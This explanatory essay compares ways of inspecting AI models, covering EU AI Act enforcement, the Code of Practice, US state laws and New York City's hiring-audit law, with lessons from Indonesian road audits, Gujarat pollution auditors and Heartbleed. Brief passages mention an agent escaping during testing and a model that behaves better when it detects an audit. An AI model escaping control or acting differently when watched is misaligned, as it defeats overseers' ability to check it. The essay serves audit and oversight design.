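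On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so it had not yet used its power to demand the models in either case.

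The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Asking questions takes little effort and may settle many doubts, but the answers come from the company under suspicion. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders, supported by Stuart Russell among others, objecting that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

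The AI Office has staff who could begin inspections. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. METR's study of Anthropic took about 1,100 hours. If 40 people each worked 1,700 hours a year, a tenth of their time would cover about six such studies a year. The office would still need staff who can use the tools, and it would need companies to cooperate in explaining their systems.

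A legal dispute over the Act's research exemption could matter more than staffing. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand the weights of a released model but might have no power over the tests in which an agent escaped. Apollo argues for embedded evaluators because of the danger during testing.

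### Access terms in the Code of Practice

Companies can show that they obey the Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. This duty doesn't depend on the Commission sending inspectors. Adequate access for the evaluators can include activations, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

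This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted in 2024. But in January 2026, when the code already existed, Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely if ever received internals or chains of thought. Some companies have since become more open with chains of thought. Two exemptions could still limit the code's effect. A company needs no outside evaluator if its model is proven to be as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. A company that offered terms no evaluator would accept might claim the second exemption. To judge whether its efforts were reasonable, the AI Office would need to see the company's offers and the replies.

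The office is also working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July it discussed a scoring system with experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces that the office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027.

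None of this helps the nurse much, because unfair treatment by one hiring tool is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk systems, a separate category that national authorities supervise. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, those authorities can get full access to a system's documentation and its training and testing data. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient. The maker in the running example offers its weights first. Starting with records and data, as European law does, seems better because outside reviewers have so far learned little from weights.

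However, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems, including hiring tools, until December 2027, so the nurse would have to wait.

### X and the Digital Services Act

The EU has used inspection powers against social networks for longer. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has applied to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can order such a platform to explain how its recommendation system works and how it tested that system. It can also demand access to databases and algorithms, and inspect the company's premises. The platform must pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or 1% for offences such as giving misleading answers.

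Researchers also have the right to request data, without waiting for the Commission to take an interest. They can ask for data that is already public on a platform, and since October 2025 those approved by a national regulator can apply for internal data to study systemic risks.

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about the recommendation system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep records of further changes until the end of that year, and asked for access to some of the company's technical interfaces. A feed changes constantly, so without those records an inspector who examined the system in December could learn little about what users saw in March.

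In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertisement archive was not transparent enough, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The decision did not rule on the recommendation system, and in January 2026 the Commission widened that part of the investigation to cover X's switch to a system based on the AI model Grok. The first penalty came two years after the proceedings opened and punished faults that people could detect from outside. The investigation of the recommendation system, a harder question that needed inside access, took longer.

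The researchers' case also shows that access can go unused because of obstacles, not only lack of interest. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. The Commission has made similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, whose procedures it considered too burdensome. An outsider should therefore check what applicants had to do before concluding that nobody wanted to inspect a model.

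### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar rules from 1 January 2027 but require incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

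Both laws rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. Officials can hold a company to its published framework, and an employee who knows the framework is false can report the company. But readers can't tell from the framework whether the company follows it. The fines are also much smaller than Europe's. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while a European fine of 3% would be $600 million.

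Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers will know that an audit is coming every year, and in the inspection model that kind of commitment is a deterrent. The result then depends on what the auditors can find. The audits don't start until 2028, so nobody can yet say how thorough they will be.

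### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit deals with outcomes and needs no access to weights. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If the hiring model recommends 30% of men and 24% of women,

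$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{24\%}{30\%}=0.80$$

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This model would narrowly pass that test, although it failed the five-point rule in the earlier example. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very low one and keep using the tool, though anyone who wanted to sue could use the posted ratio as evidence.

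Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit could mean the employer had no such tool, had decided its tool didn't count, or had ignored the law.

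Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply, so the worst results may never have been published. Wright and colleagues also found that job seekers would get little benefit from the law because the information was hard to find and use.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the department had received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's helpline, about three quarters of their calls never reached the right place. The low number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence of how many employers complied.

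Reviewing employers directly didn't work well either. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the department detected about 6% of them and missed violations that take no technical skill to understand, such as a missing web page.

The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year with an unaudited tool could cost $546,500. But with a 6% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to about $32,000, even if the department reviews every employer and always imposes the maximum. An employer could reasonably decide that publishing nothing is safer than publishing a bad ratio.

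Local Law 144 gave the public a right to see audits, but in most cases no audit was available. The law is the closest match to the hiring model, and its record is evidence against relying on a right to inspect when nobody checks compliance. It doesn't show that mandatory audits fail when a regulator checks for them.

### Audits of Indonesian roads

Experiments in other fields have measured the effects of inspections. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. Before building began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that they were certain to be audited.

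To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the villages had used. Olken's team surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages to estimate what each road had cost. The team counted the difference between this estimate and the spending in the village's accounts as missing money. Some material always disappears during building, so the team had built test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

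About 28% of spending went missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with about 19% in villages told they would certainly be audited. Because the villages were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that a credible promise of inspection changes behaviour. But a 25-fold increase in the audit rate removed less than a third of the losses. Auditors often found procedural faults that were hard to prosecute, so raising p to 100% left the other terms in the deterrence formula low. Some village officials also seem to have switched to favouritism that the audits didn't catch, since audited projects hired more of their relatives.

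In some villages, Olken's team also handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of those villages it added anonymous comment forms. More people came and spoke, but total losses hardly changed. Villagers did reduce the theft of wages, which would have come out of their own pay. They did much less about the theft of materials, because everybody shares the benefit of a good road and each person can leave the complaining to others. An open offer to inspect a hiring model gives people the same reason to leave the work to others.

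### Who chooses the auditor

An audit done on schedule can still be worthless. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, made polluting plants hire a private auditor every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to please them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians checked some of the auditors' readings by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

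Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent readings showed that 59% did, and many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

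The reform changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the fees or the repeat readings. It also relied on a regulator that could punish plants once it had accurate numbers. The result is still directly relevant to AI because, under both Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act, the company under audit pays the auditor and in practice usually chooses one too. OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors. METR and Transluce take no payment, so they avoid one of the pressures Gujarat's auditors faced, but OpenAI can still decide whether to invite them back.

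In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants in Gujarat and had the regulator choose the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. When the regulator used its own judgment, it visited the plants it suspected most up to ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. The economists estimated that the visits it chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

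This complicates the case for inspecting a random sample of hiring models. Under random selection, a developer can't predict that it will escape inspection, but the regulator wastes visits if it already knows where to look. Gujarat's inspectors had years of readings and could see smoke. A regulator of hiring models has no comparable evidence until employers publish interview rates, so it would probably have to start with random checks and focus on suspicious models later.

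### Faults that are hard to recognise

Road auditors can recognize missing gravel, and two technicians with working instruments should get about the same reading from a chimney. Audits of a hiring model's outcomes are similar, because two auditors with the same applications and definitions should calculate the same impact ratio. A regulator could therefore catch a dishonest auditor by repeating some of the calculations. The lessons from Indonesia and Gujarat probably carry over fairly well to this kind of audit, although the size of the effects may differ.

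They carry over less well to the inside of a model. If an auditor reports that the activations show no sign of bias, a second auditor who agrees may have missed the same bias. A regulator could check auditors by giving them some models with planted biases among the real ones, as experimenters do in auditing games. Poor results in some of those games suggest that even honest auditors would miss a good deal. A model might also behave better when it detects an audit, unlike a road being inspected by an engineer.

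Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, shows how long a fault can survive in code that experts can read. OpenSSL protected a large share of the world's websites, and its source code was public. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, but the software did not check this number. A sender who supplied one letter and claimed 64,000 got back the letter along with other data from the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

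A programmer had submitted the code at the end of 2011, and a colleague reviewed it without noticing the mistake. OpenSSL released it in March 2012. A team at Google and another at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and it became public in April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the flaw had initially affected between 24% and 55% of popular sites that used encryption.

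For two years, anyone could read the flawed OpenSSL code, but apparently nobody who would report the flaw recognised it. Wealthy companies depended on OpenSSL, yet its developers received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had very little paid time for review. Openness did eventually help, because outsiders could confirm the flaw and check the repair. One case can't show whether closed software would have done worse, because flaws in closed software may never become public.

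Heartbleed was also easier to fix than a biased model. Once the finders had located the fault, the developers could repair it by adding a few lines of code to check the message's length. A reviewer who discovered that the hiring model marks down career breaks could not point to a faulty line of code. The maker would have to retrain the model or adjust its activations, then test whether the bias had gone.
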